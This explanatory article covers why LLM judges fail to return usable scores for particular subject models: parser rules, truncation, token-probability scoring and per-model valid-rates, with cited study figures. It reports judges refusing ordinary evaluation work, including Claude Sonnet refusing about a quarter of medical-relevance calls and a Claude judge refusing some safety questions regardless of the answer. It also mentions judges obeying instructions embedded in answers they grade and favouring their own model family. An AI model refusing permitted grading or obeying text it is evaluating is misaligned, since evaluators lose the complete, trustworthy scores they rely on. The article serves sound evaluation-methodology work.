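# When an LLM judge cannot score another model's answers: compatibility between judge and subject

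## What does it mean for a judge to be compatible with the model it scores?

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores the output of another model. Evaluators use one when no simple rule can score an answer, as with essays, long scientific explanations or open conversation. Human experts can grade such answers, but they are slow and expensive. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* that cheaper automatic methods, which count overlapping words or look for a matching string, often fail when a good answer uses unexpected phrasing. The name "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

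A judge is compatible with a subject (the model under evaluation) if it returns valid scores for that subject's answers and those scores are accurate enough for the purpose. Compatibility depends on the pair, because a judge can fail to return usable scores mostly on one model's answers and may still work well on every other model in the evaluation.

### From an answer to a score

NVIDIA's *Evaluate with LLM-as-a-Judge*, a guide to the company's evaluation software, gives a simple example. The question is "What is the capital of France?" and the subject's answer is "The capital of France is Paris." A prompt template combines both with a rubric, or grading instructions, in a message to the judge. The judge must rate the answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for accuracy, and reply in JSON, a standard format for labelled data. It replies with two labelled numbers. A parser, which is ordinary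 code, then finds the label "accuracy" and takes the number beside it. The software does this for every answer and reports the mean and the number of scores used to calculate it.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, uses letter grades by default. According to its *Model Grading* page, the judge reasons in prose and ends with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. The parser takes the last grade in the reply, so it ignores any grade the judge quoted earlier from the subject's answer.

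An LLM judge is one way to score a subject's answers. Another is a fixed rule, such as searching a multiple-choice answer for a letter from A to D. The parser reads the subject's answer when a fixed rule does the scoring, but the judge's reply when a judge does.

If the parser finds nothing it can use, both tools record the score as NaN, "not a number". Inspect then leaves that answer out of the average. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* works through a run of four answers: one correct, one incorrect, one lost to a software error during scoring, and one for which the parser could not read the judge's reply. The reported accuracy is 0.5. Half the answers have dropped out, and the 0.5 would look exactly the same if all four had received scores and two had been correct. (Inspect does report the counts separately, for those who look.)

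### One answer at a time, or two

The Paris example is single-answer grading. The other common arrangement is pairwise comparison, where the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes this as a mapping from $(Q, R_1, R_2)$ to $(C, V)$, where $Q$ is the question, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the answers, $C$ is an optional explanation and $V$ is the verdict.

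Zheng and colleagues note that single-answer grading can miss subtle differences and that absolute scores may shift if the judge model changes. With pairwise comparison, the number of comparisons grows quickly as models are added, since ten models make 45 pairs. Pairwise comparison also needs a second answer, which some evaluations do not have.

Missing scores are a bigger problem in pairwise comparisons. Many judges favour whichever answer comes first, so evaluators often run each comparison twice, swapping the order. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of the judge in the Arena-Hard benchmark, required a readable verdict from both orders, so one invalid output removed the prompt from every comparison involving that setup. If each call succeeds 90% of the time and failures are independent, only 81% of prompts remain.

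Failures need not be independent, though. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), a second judge separately scored both answers in 1,400 head-to-head battles. It returned usable scores for 2,765 of the 2,800 answers, and for both answers in 1,373 battles, so one score was missing in 19 battles and both were missing in 8. If failures were independent at that rate, we would expect both scores to be missing in fewer than one battle. Something the two answers shared, most plausibly the prompt, probably made failure more likely.

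The order of the answers can also affect whether a judge returns a valid verdict. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. LLaMA-3.1-70B returned 97.9% of the expected verdicts in the original order, but only 70.7% of decisions had a valid verdict in both orders. Checking only the original order would have missed most of these failures.

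### Valid-rate

A valid score is one that the parser can read and that lies on the allowed scale, whether or not it is correct. For a judge $j$ and a subject $s$, the valid-rate is

$$V(j,s) = \frac{\text{valid scores from } j \text{ on the answers of } s}{\text{answers of } s \text{ submitted to } j}$$

Researchers report this quantity under several names. Mikhailov and colleagues report a "valid-verdict rate". *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports the complement, a "no-decision rate" that combines refusals with failures to produce a valid verdict. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) records refusals and invalid replies separately, since a request that the provider flags as declined is a different kind of failure from a garbled reply, even though neither yields a score. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), a study of automatically generated test questions,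 reports the "unusable" share because a high one "would make every other column meaningless".

A judge's valid-rate depends on which scores count as invalid and on whether it is calculated per score or per answer. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five judges score 1,200 answers from fine-tuned models that coach dental hygiene students. Each answer needed seven scores, so each judge should have returned 8,400. Qwen3.8-27B left out 54 and returned another 671 that fell between the permitted levels. Its valid-rate is 99.4% if those 671 are rounded to the nearest level and 91.4% if they are counted as invalid. Gemma-4-31B-it omitted only 1.6% of its scores, but 10.4% of the answers lacked at least one.

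The share of judge outputs that yield a score also depends on the parser. In *PRIMEAPE*, 76.9% of judge outputs followed the requested format strictly, while a more tolerant parser recovered 90.5% of the expected verdicts. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) documents judges that returned well-formed but empty JSON, from which no parser can extract a score. A valid-rate therefore describes a judge together with its template, parser and settings, and needs to be measured again if any of them changes.

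The subject's answers belong on that list because they are part of the judge's input. Their length, format or content can cause a failure that another subject's answers would not. A rate pooled over all subjects hides this. If $K$ subjects answer the same number of questions, the pooled rate is the average of their separate rates, so a subject whose answers receive no valid scores lowers it by at most $1/K$, or five percentage points with twenty subjects.

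*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar case, in which the scorer was a fixed search pattern applied to the subjects' answers. The arithmetic is the same as for a judge. The following failure rates are for twenty of the tested models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Answers included | Parser failures | Valid-rate |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty models | 6.0% | 94.0% |
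| All except EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| The three EuroLLM models together | 32.6% | 67.4% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| EuroLLM 22B | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The reassuring pooled rate of 94% includes a model whose answers the scorer could almost never read. Separating the results by model family is still too coarse, since the EuroLLM rate of 67.4% doesn't describe any of the family's three models. Only the rate for each subject model shows where the loss is. That rate also depends on the task. The parser failed on 66.3% of EuroLLM 1.7B's answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and on 98.7% of its answers to the easier half of ARC.

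### A readable score and a right score

A judge is compatible with the model it scores if the parser can obtain a score and that score is accurate enough. Either condition can fail while the other holds.

Only the first fails when a judge reaches a sound verdict but the parser misses it. NVIDIA gives the example of a reply that calls an answer accurate and well written, then ends with "SCORE: 5". The parser's default method looks for the score only at the start of the reply, so it returns NaN instead of 5.

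*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on a dummy subject that answered every trivia question with the word "Sure". The judges had to reply "correct" or "incorrect", and some, notably Llama-2 70B, marked a significant number of these answers as correct. A parser can read the word "correct", so each of these mistakes still counts as a valid verdict in the judge's valid-rate.

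Even when the judge's verdict is right, the code that parses it can also record the wrong score. In a pilot run for *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the parser recorded the judge's verdicts on a small model's trivia answers as 190 correct, 10 retracted and none incorrect. It had searched each reply for the string CORRECT first, and INCORRECT contains that string. The researchers caught the bug because a model that small could not have answered every question correctly at first, and they had read some of its wrong answers themselves.

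"Valid" has two meanings here. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies measurement theory to LLM judges. In that theory, a measurement is valid when its scores accurately reflect the concept under study. A score that counts as valid in a valid-rate meets a much weaker requirement. Getting the same score again doesn't show that it is accurate either. Bellibatlu and colleagues deliberately treat correctness as a separate question from stability, so a judge that makes the same mistake under two wordings of an instruction gets a perfect stability score.

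How accurate a judge must be depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In tests by Thakur and colleagues, Mistral 7B agreed with humans only moderately on individual answers, yet it ranked nine subjects in nearly the same order as humans did. It might be adequate for choosing between models, but it would be a poor choice for reporting how many questions each one got right. A judge's accuracy can also differ from one subject to the next. Singh and colleagues use a related term, "backward-compatibility", for whether a judge trained on newer models' answers can accurately assess those of older models. Their term covers accuracy but not readability.

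### When the judge is not at fault

A score may be missing or low because the subject wrote nothing, refused, or ignored the required format, and not because of the judge. Inspect handles these cases according to which model's output failed. An answer that lacks the required format counts as incorrect and stays in the average, but if the judge's verdict is unreadable, the answer is left unscored and excluded from the average.

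*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, gives a clear example of subject failure. Asked to name the category of a software weakness, a model mentioned the right one while reasoning, later contradicted itself and never settled on a final answer. The judge correctly recorded that there was no final answer. That result is valid and belongs in the subject's score. Counting it as a judge failure would make the subject look better than it was and wrongly blame the judge, whose replies matched the requested format in at least 99.99% of its 486,620 calls.

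*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) draws the line differently from Inspect. When a multiple-choice answer fits no expected pattern, the benchmark sends it to a judge, which decides whether the answer indicates the correct letter. It then calculates accuracy only over the answers that received a score and reports the number of unscored answers alongside. The choice of rule would largely determine the accuracy of a subject like EuroLLM 1.7B. Treating its unreadable ARC-Challenge answers as wrong caps its accuracy at 2.4%, whatever its ability in science. Leaving them out bases its accuracy on about one answer in forty. Sending them to a judge at least tests whether the model answered in a form that the search pattern missed, and the benchmark records which method produced each verdict, so readers can tell which scores came from the judge.

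Favouritism is a separate problem, because a judge may return a readable score for every answer and still be too generous to models from its own family. Zheng and colleagues named this tendency self-enhancement bias. In *BrainTRACE* (2026), a benchmark on brain scans, the regular judge, a GPT model, passed 17 of 52 sampled answers from GPT-5.4 (32.7%), while judges from the Gemini and Claude families each passed 8 (15.4%). The comparison cannot establish which judges were right, but a valid-rate would not reveal the gap, because a generous score is as easy to parse as a fair one.

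A judge can also fail to score answers from a model in its own family. On DeShong and colleagues' instruction-following measure, the Qwen judge left 25 scores missing, 19 of them for answers from the Qwen subject. Each of the two subjects supplied 600 answers, so the judge failed to score 3.2% of the Qwen subject's answers and 1.0% of the other's. By its own criterion, the study found no sign that this judge favoured its family in the scores it did return.

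## Why does a judge fail to return a usable score?

The Qwen subject had missing scores even though it belonged to the same model family as the judge, so the cause must be more specific than family. Scoring can fail at any step between the subject's answer and the parsed score. The results file often shows NaN whichever step failed, but the raw logs usually contain enough information to distinguish the failures.

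### What reaches the judge

The judge may never see the answer. Many services that run reasoning models return the model's working in one field and its final answer in another, and an evaluation program may read only the answer field. If the subject's server has the wrong settings and puts everything in the reasoning field, the subject could write 3,000 words ending with "so the metal is potassium" and the judge would get a prompt with a blank where the answer should be. The judge might reply that there is nothing to evaluate, which leaves the parser without a score. It might also give the blank the lowest mark, which counts as a valid score. This failure is visible in the logs, where the subject's call used thousands of output tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write) but the answer inside the judge's prompt is empty.

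An answer can also be cut short because evaluators limit how much a subject may write. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), which measured how training a model on one narrow task can make it misbehave elsewhere, allowed 600 tokens for each open-ended answer. A judge can often grade an incomplete answer, and the low mark it gives is valid. A cut during the reasoning causes more trouble. For instance, *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* has a search pattern for answers that follow a closed reasoning block, but a subject that runs out of tokens while still reasoning never closes the block. The log for the subject's call then records the length limit as the reason it stopped.

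Scores can also be lost when the judge lacks context. Some of Domingues and colleagues' test items follow an earlier question with the challenge "Are you sure?" When the judge saw only the challenge, it sometimes rated a short but reasonable reply as incoherent. The rating was readable, but the benchmark scores behaviour only for coherent answers, so a low coherence rating removes the answer from the main result. Adding the earlier conversation to the coherence prompt fixed the problem.

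A judge can also receive too much text. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* removes a subject's reasoning before judging so that a long trace "cannot dwarf the actual answer", and Domingues and colleagues switched reasoning off in the four subjects that had it. Without either step, the judge receives the full reasoning trace along with the answer. Say a subject considers Quito for two pages, then Bogotá, and finally answers "Lima". The judge may grade Quito by mistake, or discuss all three cities and reach its own length limit before giving a score. If the trace exceeds the judge's context window, the most text it can take in at once, the service may reject the call or the software may drop part of the prompt, possibly including the grading instructions. In the logs, the failed calls have far more input tokens than the successful ones.

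Markup left in the subject's answer is a less obvious cause. Chat models use control tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and families often use different ones. Software normally removes them from an answer. If it doesn't, the subject's end-of-turn marker ends up in the judge's prompt as text. To a judge from another family, the marker is probably just a few odd characters. The problem may be worse with a judge from the same family, because its tokenizer (the code that divides text into tokens) can turn those characters back into the real control token. The user's turn then appears to end before the instructions on how to reply. The marker is there in the raw prompt, though some log viewers hide control tokens.

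Models can also learn markers from fine-tuning. One training set in Domingues and colleagues' collection teaches a model to wrap every answer in start and end markers, which they say to strip before judging.

Ordinary formatting can cause a parser to fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 137 English questions in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, and 34 of its multiple-choice answers matched none of the scorer's six search patterns. For about 90% of the models tested, every answer matched. The benchmark's fallback judge marked all 34 correct, so the problem was only their format. That scorer was a fixed rule, but an answer's format can also make a judge's reply hard to parse. For example, if a subject ends each answer with "Confidence: 9 out of 10" and the judge quotes that line before giving its own score, the reply contains several numbers that the parser could extract.

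The judge may also continue the answer, or follow instructions in it, instead of grading it. A language model predicts what text comes next, and the subject's answer is part of the text the judge has to continue. For example, if the task was to write instructions for a travel chatbot and the subject wrote "You are a travel assistant. Reply only with a list of hotels," the judge may reply with a list of hotels. If the subject stops halfway through a story, the judge may finish it. These replies look normal in the logs because they are fluent and end normally, so someone has to read them to see that they contain no assessment.

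Text inside an answer can also sway a judge without stopping it from grading. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added notes to answers saying that most earlier reviewers had disliked the answer. The average score from one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 5.84 to 4.28 out of 10. Across the changes they made to the answers, the mix of unreadable replies barely changed, with each type staying within about one percentage point. The notes were meant only to influence the grade and gave the judge no other task, so the result is weak evidence about answers that contain instructions.

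### What the judge sends back

A judge can read the whole answer and still decline to score it. The refusal may come from the model itself or from a filter that the provider runs around it. Suppose one subject declines to answer a question about a dangerous chemical and another gives detailed steps. The judge scores the first subject's refusal but declines to score the second subject's steps, so the missing scores all belong to the subject that answered.

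Providers flag refusals in different ways. Bellibatlu and colleagues list "refusal" for Anthropic, "content_filter" for services that follow OpenAI's format, and "SAFETY" or "RECITATION" for Google. A program that recognises only one of these will miss refusals from the other providers' judges and may record them as badly formatted replies, leading the evaluator to try to fix a formatting problem that doesn't exist. A judge can refuse in prose without any flag, and under Bellibatlu and colleagues' definitions that reply counts as malformed. They also note that rewording the instructions can change whether a judge answers.

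The word "refusal" in a judge's reply may mean that the subject refused, not the judge. Domingues and colleagues told their judges to answer REFUSAL when the subject had declined the request. A parser that treats this valid verdict as the judge's own refusal would throw away good data, mostly for the most cautious subjects.

A reply can also stop before the score because judges, like subjects, have length limits. A judge that writes a long explanation may reach its limit mid-sentence: "Looking at this response, the account of photosynthesis is mostly accurate, but it". In the log, such a reply has exactly the maximum number of tokens. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave all their judges 1,024 tokens because, with a tight limit, the fragment is kept as the judge's answer. The subject may also contribute, since a long answer with many claims gives the judge more to discuss. The opposite failure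 is a judge that never stops, which Mikhailov and colleagues catch by rejecting any reply longer than 10,000 characters.

Truncation is easy to misdiagnose. In pilot runs for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how often judges change their verdicts, the parser could read only about 76% of one judge's replies. The researchers traced the losses to a bug in how the replies were generated, although the judge's verbosity would have been a natural explanation. The failures did not cluster on any identifiable group of prompts, and they almost disappeared once the software forced replies into a fixed structure.

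Other replies are complete and contain a judgement that a person could understand, but not in the form the parser expects. On a scale from 1 to 10, a judge might write "Score: high", which has no number to extract, "7–8", which has two, or "11", which is outside the scale. In the logs, these replies look ordinary and end normally.

A parser that guesses what the judge meant adds its own interpretation to the results. A person would probably turn "7–8" into 7.5, but "high" could be anything from 7 to 10. Mikhailov and colleagues accept "A/B/Tie: B", where the judge has copied the list of options and then chosen one. They reject "A/B/Tie" and "B/Tie", where it has not chosen one, and never infer a verdict from free text. *Behind Aggregate Scores* searches for the final verdict label in double brackets, tries single brackets if that fails, and never fills in a missing verdict.

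A search pattern that matches a digit from 1 to 9 without checking where the number ends will extract 1 from "10" and 8 from "85". Both results look like valid scores on a ten-point scale, so there is no sign of failure.

### How often ordinary judges fail

Xu and colleagues counted these failures for seven judges. Each judge had to rate an answer with a single whole number from 1 to 10, using at most 16 tokens. The answers came from six models. The parser counted a reply as a failure if it contained no whole number, a number outside the scale, or several numbers with no sign of which was the score. The last four columns of the table below divide each judge's failures by type.

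| Judge | Replies with no valid score | Grade in words | Off the scale | Range | Cut off before the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 31% | 24% | 14% | 31% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.1% | 28% | 21% | 11% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.8% | 22% | 19% | 12% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.6% | 30% | 22% | 14% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.4% | 27% | 25% | 16% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.1% | 35% | 28% | 19% | 18% |
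| GPT-4.1 | 0.9% | 42% | 26% | 21% | 11% |

About 26 in 1,000 replies from Llama-3.1-8B had no valid score. Roughly eight of those gave a grade in words, eight stopped too early, six gave a score outside the scale and four gave a range. There is no column for refusals, so any that occurred must be counted in the other columns.

The figures for truncated replies are not fully consistent. For Qwen3-14B, 47% of 1.8% means that about 0.8% of all replies stopped before the score, but the reported share that reached the length limit is only 0.4%. The figures for Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B show the same discrepancy on a smaller scale. This doesn't affect the overall failure rates, but the last column is only a rough guide for these three judges.

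Failure rates below 3% are normal for a simple request like this one, so a loss of a quarter of calls needs an explanation. Other tasks can be harder. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 25 judges on four tasks, and in roughly a fifth of the 100 judge-task combinations, more than 3% of calls ended in a refusal or a malformed reply. When rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, no judge failed on more than 0.8% of calls. When choosing the more relevant of two passages from a medical collection, Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of calls and returned malformed output on another 22.4%, while 23 of the 25 judges refused none.

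Some published failure rates may be lower than the judge's first-attempt rate. *Behind Aggregate Scores* re-ran fourteen Claude prompts whose verdicts had failed to parse, and its Gemini software requeued failed prompts whenever a run resumed. Retrying is sensible if the aim is a complete dataset, but a count made afterwards misses the failures that a retry fixed.

Xu and colleagues also pooled the answers of all six subjects when calculating their failure rates. They chose a subject at random for each question, so each subject supplied about a sixth of the answers. If all of Llama-3.1-8B's failures as a judge had involved one subject, it would have failed to score about 16% of that subject's answers. The equivalent figure for GPT-4.1 is about 5%. The pooled rates therefore rule out a judge that failed to score nearly all of one subject's answers, but the failures could still have been spread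 fairly unevenly across subjects.

### Scoring from token probabilities

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Some evaluators calculate a score from these probabilities instead of parsing a written reply. If the judge's probability is split between 80 and 90, the score falls between them, whereas a written reply would give only one of the two.

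Domingues and colleagues use this method. Their judge must answer with one token, either a number from 0 to 100 or the word REFUSAL, which signals that the subject declined. Let $\mathcal N$ be the set of tokens that are valid scores, $p(t)$ the probability of token $t$, and $p(\text{REF})$ the probability of the refusal token. The numeric mass is the total probability on valid scores:

$$m_{\text{num}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal N} p(t)$$

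Adding the probability of a refusal gives the decisive mass:

$$m_{\text{dec}} = m_{\text{num}} + p(\text{REF})$$

The score is an average of the valid numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

$$s = \frac{1}{m_{\text{num}}} \sum_{t \in \mathcal N} \text{int}(t)\,p(t)$$

If $m_{\text{dec}}$ is below 0.25, the benchmark leaves the answer out of its main analysis and reports it separately. Otherwise it records a refusal when $p(\text{REF})$ is greater than $m_{\text{num}}$, and the score $s$ when it isn't.

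Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.06 to "80", 0.04 to "90" and 0.05 to a refusal. The numeric mass is 0.10 and the decisive mass is 0.15, so the benchmark excludes the answer. The score would have been

$$s = \frac{80 \times 0.06 + 90 \times 0.04}{0.10} = 84$$

The score of 84 looks normal even though the numeric mass was small. The formula would have given the same score if the probabilities had been 0.30 for "80" and 0.20 for "90", because it divides by the numeric mass. Only the separate check on decisive mass distinguishes a judge that was likely to give a number from one that was likely to do something else.

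The other 0.85 in the example went to tokens that are neither scores nor refusals. Perhaps the judge was about to write "The response is safe, so I would give it 85." A parser reading the full sentence could have found that score. A judge that reasons before answering has the same problem, since its first token begins the reasoning. Domingues and colleagues accepted only judges that had no reasoning mode or let them turn it off. This failure is visible in the stored probabilities, where ordinary words such as "The" or "I" rank above every number.

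The choice of cut-off matters more than the number of complete failures suggests. An earlier run of the benchmark produced about 252,000 eligible responses. Of these, 1,433 (0.6%) had no usable probability on a number. For another 20,935 (8.3%), most of the probability was on something other than a number, but a score could still be recovered. A stricter cut-off could turn some of these into missing scores. The recovered scores may also be less trustworthy. On about twenty such responses, the two judges the researchers eventually chose agreed only weakly with a human, with kappas of 0.22 and 0.32 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), though this sample is too small to conclude much more.

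The method also needs a provider that reveals the token probabilities. GPT-6 Astra rejects requests for them. The GPT-5.1 to 5.6 models return probabilities for at most five tokens, down from twenty in the previous generation, and sometimes return only the refusal token. An evaluator then can't tell a real refusal from an answer that the judge would have scored, because the number tokens are missing from the list. These failures appear in the logs as a rejected request or an unusually short list of tokens, whichever model wrote the answers.

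### When "85" is two tokens

Reading only the first token works if every permitted score is a single token. Some tokenizers have one token for "85", while others split it into "8" and "5". Domingues and colleagues, who screened 25 candidate judges, report that the Qwen and Gemma models split numbers into digits. The Llama 3.1 and 3.3 models and the GPT models whose probabilities they could read have a single token for each integer from 0 to 100. Tokenizers can change between versions, so checking the exact model is safer than relying on its family name.

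Suppose a judge's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, and the judge would score an answer 85 out of 100. Its first token is "8", which is also a permitted score. If it assigns a probability of 0.7 to "8" and 0.2 to "9", the numeric mass is 0.9, high enough to count as valid, and the calculated score is about 8.2. The benchmark treats scores below 30 as misaligned, so it counts a good answer as bad behaviour. The valid-rate doesn't reveal this error, but the absence of any score above 9 does.

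The same judge fails visibly if the rule accepts only multiples of 10 from 10 to 100. Then "8" is not a valid score, so the numeric mass is close to zero and the program excludes nearly every answer.

Domingues and colleagues avoided both problems by using a scale from 0 to 9 for judges that split numbers. To measure the effect of the coarser scale, they ran Llama-3.1-70B with both scales. Its verdict on whether an answer was misaligned changed for only 3.1% of responses, but its agreement with a human about which answers were refusals fell from a kappa of 0.75 to 0.56.

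The judge receives the subject's answer as text and splits it with its own tokenizer, so how the subject's tokenizer would split "85" doesn't matter. A judge with this problem therefore has it for every subject.

### Subject, judge or pairing?

A cause belongs to the subject if it would affect any judge scoring that subject's answers, and to the judge if it would affect that judge's scoring of any subject's answers. It belongs to the pairing if it depends on both something in the answers and something in the judge.

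| Cause | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|
| Answer empty, unread or cut off | The subject and the software that collects its answers |
| Long reasoning trace | The pairing: how long the trace is and how much the judge can handle |
| Control tokens left in the answer | The pairing: which markers remain and how the judge's tokenizer treats them |
| Text that the judge continues or obeys | The pairing: what the answer contains and how easily the judge loses its task |
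| Refusal by the judge | The pairing: what the answer contains and what the judge or provider will discuss |
| Reply cut off before the score | The judge and its length limit, or the pairing if one subject's answers draw longer replies |
| Grade in words, range or number off the scale | The judge and its instructions |
| Too little probability on a score or refusal | The judge and its instructions, or the pairing if it happens mostly on one subject's answers |
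| Probabilities unavailable, or scores split into several tokens | The judge alone |

These labels describe the usual case, but the prompt and the task can matter too. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* found that a large Qwen3 judge almost always gave readable replies, except when it was asked to reason step by step about material in Greek. The failure rate was high only when both conditions were present.

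If a judge scores few answers from one subject but nearly all of those from the others, a problem with the judge alone cannot fully explain the failures. A tokenizer that splits numbers, for example, would have disrupted scoring for every subject. The explanation must also involve the subject's answers, but saying that the two models come from different families may be too simple.

Knowing that the judge and subject come from different families doesn't explain why the judge failed. Switching to a subject from another family can change the length of the answers, their markup, how readily the subject discusses dangerous topics and the software that serves it, all at once. Any of these could cause the failure. Family also predicts failure poorly. A search pattern that worked almost perfectly on the output of two larger EuroLLM models failed on a smaller one, and a stray control token may do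 more damage when judge and subject share a family.

An evaluator also can't tell from the label what to fix. Suppose a judge from one family returns valid scores for only 10% of another family's answers, and the logs show that nearly all the failed replies stopped at a 16-token limit. Raising the limit might solve the problem, while switching to a judge from the subject's own family under the same limit might produce the same failures.

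## What do cases of a very low valid-rate look like?

Even the weakest judge in Xu and colleagues' tests failed on fewer than 3% of its replies, but some scorers have failed to read most of one model's answers. The clearest cases involve fixed rules that search the subject's answer directly, because the researchers later checked what the rejected answers contained.

### Rules that rejected one model's answers

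MedVision is a benchmark that tests how well models locate and measure tumours and other things in medical images. Its standard parser, which is a text-matching rule and not an LLM judge, accepts an answer only if it sits between a pair of answer tags. A model that writes "Answer: 408.2, 326.4" without the tags gets no credit, even if both measurements are right. According to the benchmark's documentation page *LLM-judge output parsing*, the parser rejected 26.2% of the 37,080 answers that eighteen models gave on the angle and distance task, and 90.8% of the answers from one of those models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

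If each model supplied the same number of answers, about 1,870 of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's 2,060 answers were rejected, out of roughly 9,700 rejections in total. The other seventeen models still had about 22% of their answers rejected on average. The rule worked poorly for many of the models, and worst for Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

The developers then had a language model, Gemma-4-31B-it, read every answer again without seeing the image or the correct measurements. It only had to find the subject's answer and quote the passage containing it. Ordinary code looked for that passage in the original text and took the digits from there, so the results could not include a number that the subject never wrote. This second reading failed on only about 0.4% of the answers across all of MedVision's tasks.

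On the angle and distance task, the "success" rate rose from 73.8% to 90.1%. The first figure is 100% minus the 26.2% of answers that the parser rejected, and the same holds for the benchmark's other two tasks, so "success" seems to mean that the software found an answer, whether or not the measurement was right. On the tumour task, Llama-3.2-11B rose from 14.5% to 97.9%, so nearly all of its apparent failures were due to format.

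That may also be true of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but MedVision gives no separate figure for it after the second reading. Overall, about 3,670 answers on the task still had no readable measurement, which is more than the 1,870 that Qwen2.5-VL-32B had lost, so the second reading could have recovered all of its lost answers or none of them. According to the documentation, a rate that is still low after the second reading may also mean that the model ran out of tokens before it answered.

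*EHR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recruitment software, shows how much unreadable answers can lower a model's score. One of its tasks requires a verdict in JSON. The official parser, which is also rule-based, could decode 298 of MiniMax-M3's 872 answers (34.2%), compared with at least 97.8% for every other system. A looser search found exactly one verdict in each of the 872 answers, and 611 of them (70.1%) were correct. Because an unreadable verdict earns zero, the model could score at most 34.2% under the official parser, less than half its accuracy under the looser search.

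### Judges that scored few answers

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, tried seven open-weight models as judges of conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. Each judge had to reason and then return its scores as JSON. After retries, Llama-3.1-8B produced readable scores for only 22% of the items, Mistral-Nemo for 47% and Gemma-2-9B for 56%. The study used the same prompt, parser and number of retries for its commercial judges.

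The Llama judge could score only a small share of the answers from the subjects, which were all from other families (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini). The difference in family is probably not the reason, because two Qwen models and Phi-4 also came from outside the subjects' families and returned clean JSON for the same kind of conversation. That doesn't show that their scores were good. Keeman and Keeman attribute the low rates to the judges' inability to produce the required format reliably.

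The study does not report the valid rates separately for each subject, but the three subjects supplied equal shares of its 3,000 messages. If they also supplied equal shares of the items in this test, the Llama judge scored at most 66% of any one subject's answers, even if every valid score fell on that subject. It therefore failed to score at least a third of each subject's answers, which suggests that the problem lies with the judge and its instructions.

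A judge can also fail on one score almost every time while its replies look fine. Keeman and Keeman later trained their own judge to return six numbers followed by a flag for whether the user was in crisis. The first version closed its JSON after the sixth number and left out the flag on nearly every item. Counting readable replies would have missed this because all six numbers were there. The researchers then moved the flag out of last place, and the next version returned it.

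In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a judge running on local hardware completed all 612 requests, but the parser accepted only 401 of its replies. The other 211 put the JSON inside a Markdown code fence (the lines of backticks around a block of code), and the parser was set to accept only bare JSON. The valid-rate depended heavily on which of two criteria the judge was applying. It was 39% under the criterion labelled neutral, with 188 of 306 replies invalid, and 92% under the one labelled strict, with 23 of 306 invalid.

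*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoided a valid-rate of zero by checking how its judge wrote numbers before scoring anything. The paper used Qwen2.5-72B to score the coherence of answers from 0 to 100, and the check showed that the judge's first token was almost always a single digit. Scores calculated from that token's probabilities would have put every answer below the minimum coherence score, and the program would have discarded all of them without raising an error. The team made the judge write out its scores in a fixed structure instead.

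Sometimes the valid-rate is zero for a particular question rather than for a particular subject. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), parsing failures removed 30 of 210 responses, including every response to two of the fifteen questions. If each question had the same number of responses, those two account for 28 of the 30 failures. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports a similar problem in evaluating a Brazilian Portuguese model with a Claude judge, which refused to score two of the six safety questions whatever the subject had answered. The developers had been averaging the other four in their report without disclosing that two were missing.

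### Missing scores within a family

DeShong and colleagues' study of dental hygiene coaches is a milder case, but its audit gives more detail about which scores were missing. Half of the answers came from versions of Qwen3-8B and half from versions of Granite-4.1-8B. The table shows how many of the 8,400 scores expected from each judge were missing.

| Judge | Missing scores | Answers missing at least one score | Metrics with the most missing scores |
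|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 137 | 125 | Correctness (57), completeness (50) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54 | 53 | Instruction following (25) |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 7 | 7 | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | None |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 0 | None |

The last two judges ran through chat interfaces and the first three on local hardware, so DeShong and colleagues caution that the zeros may not be comparable with the other figures.

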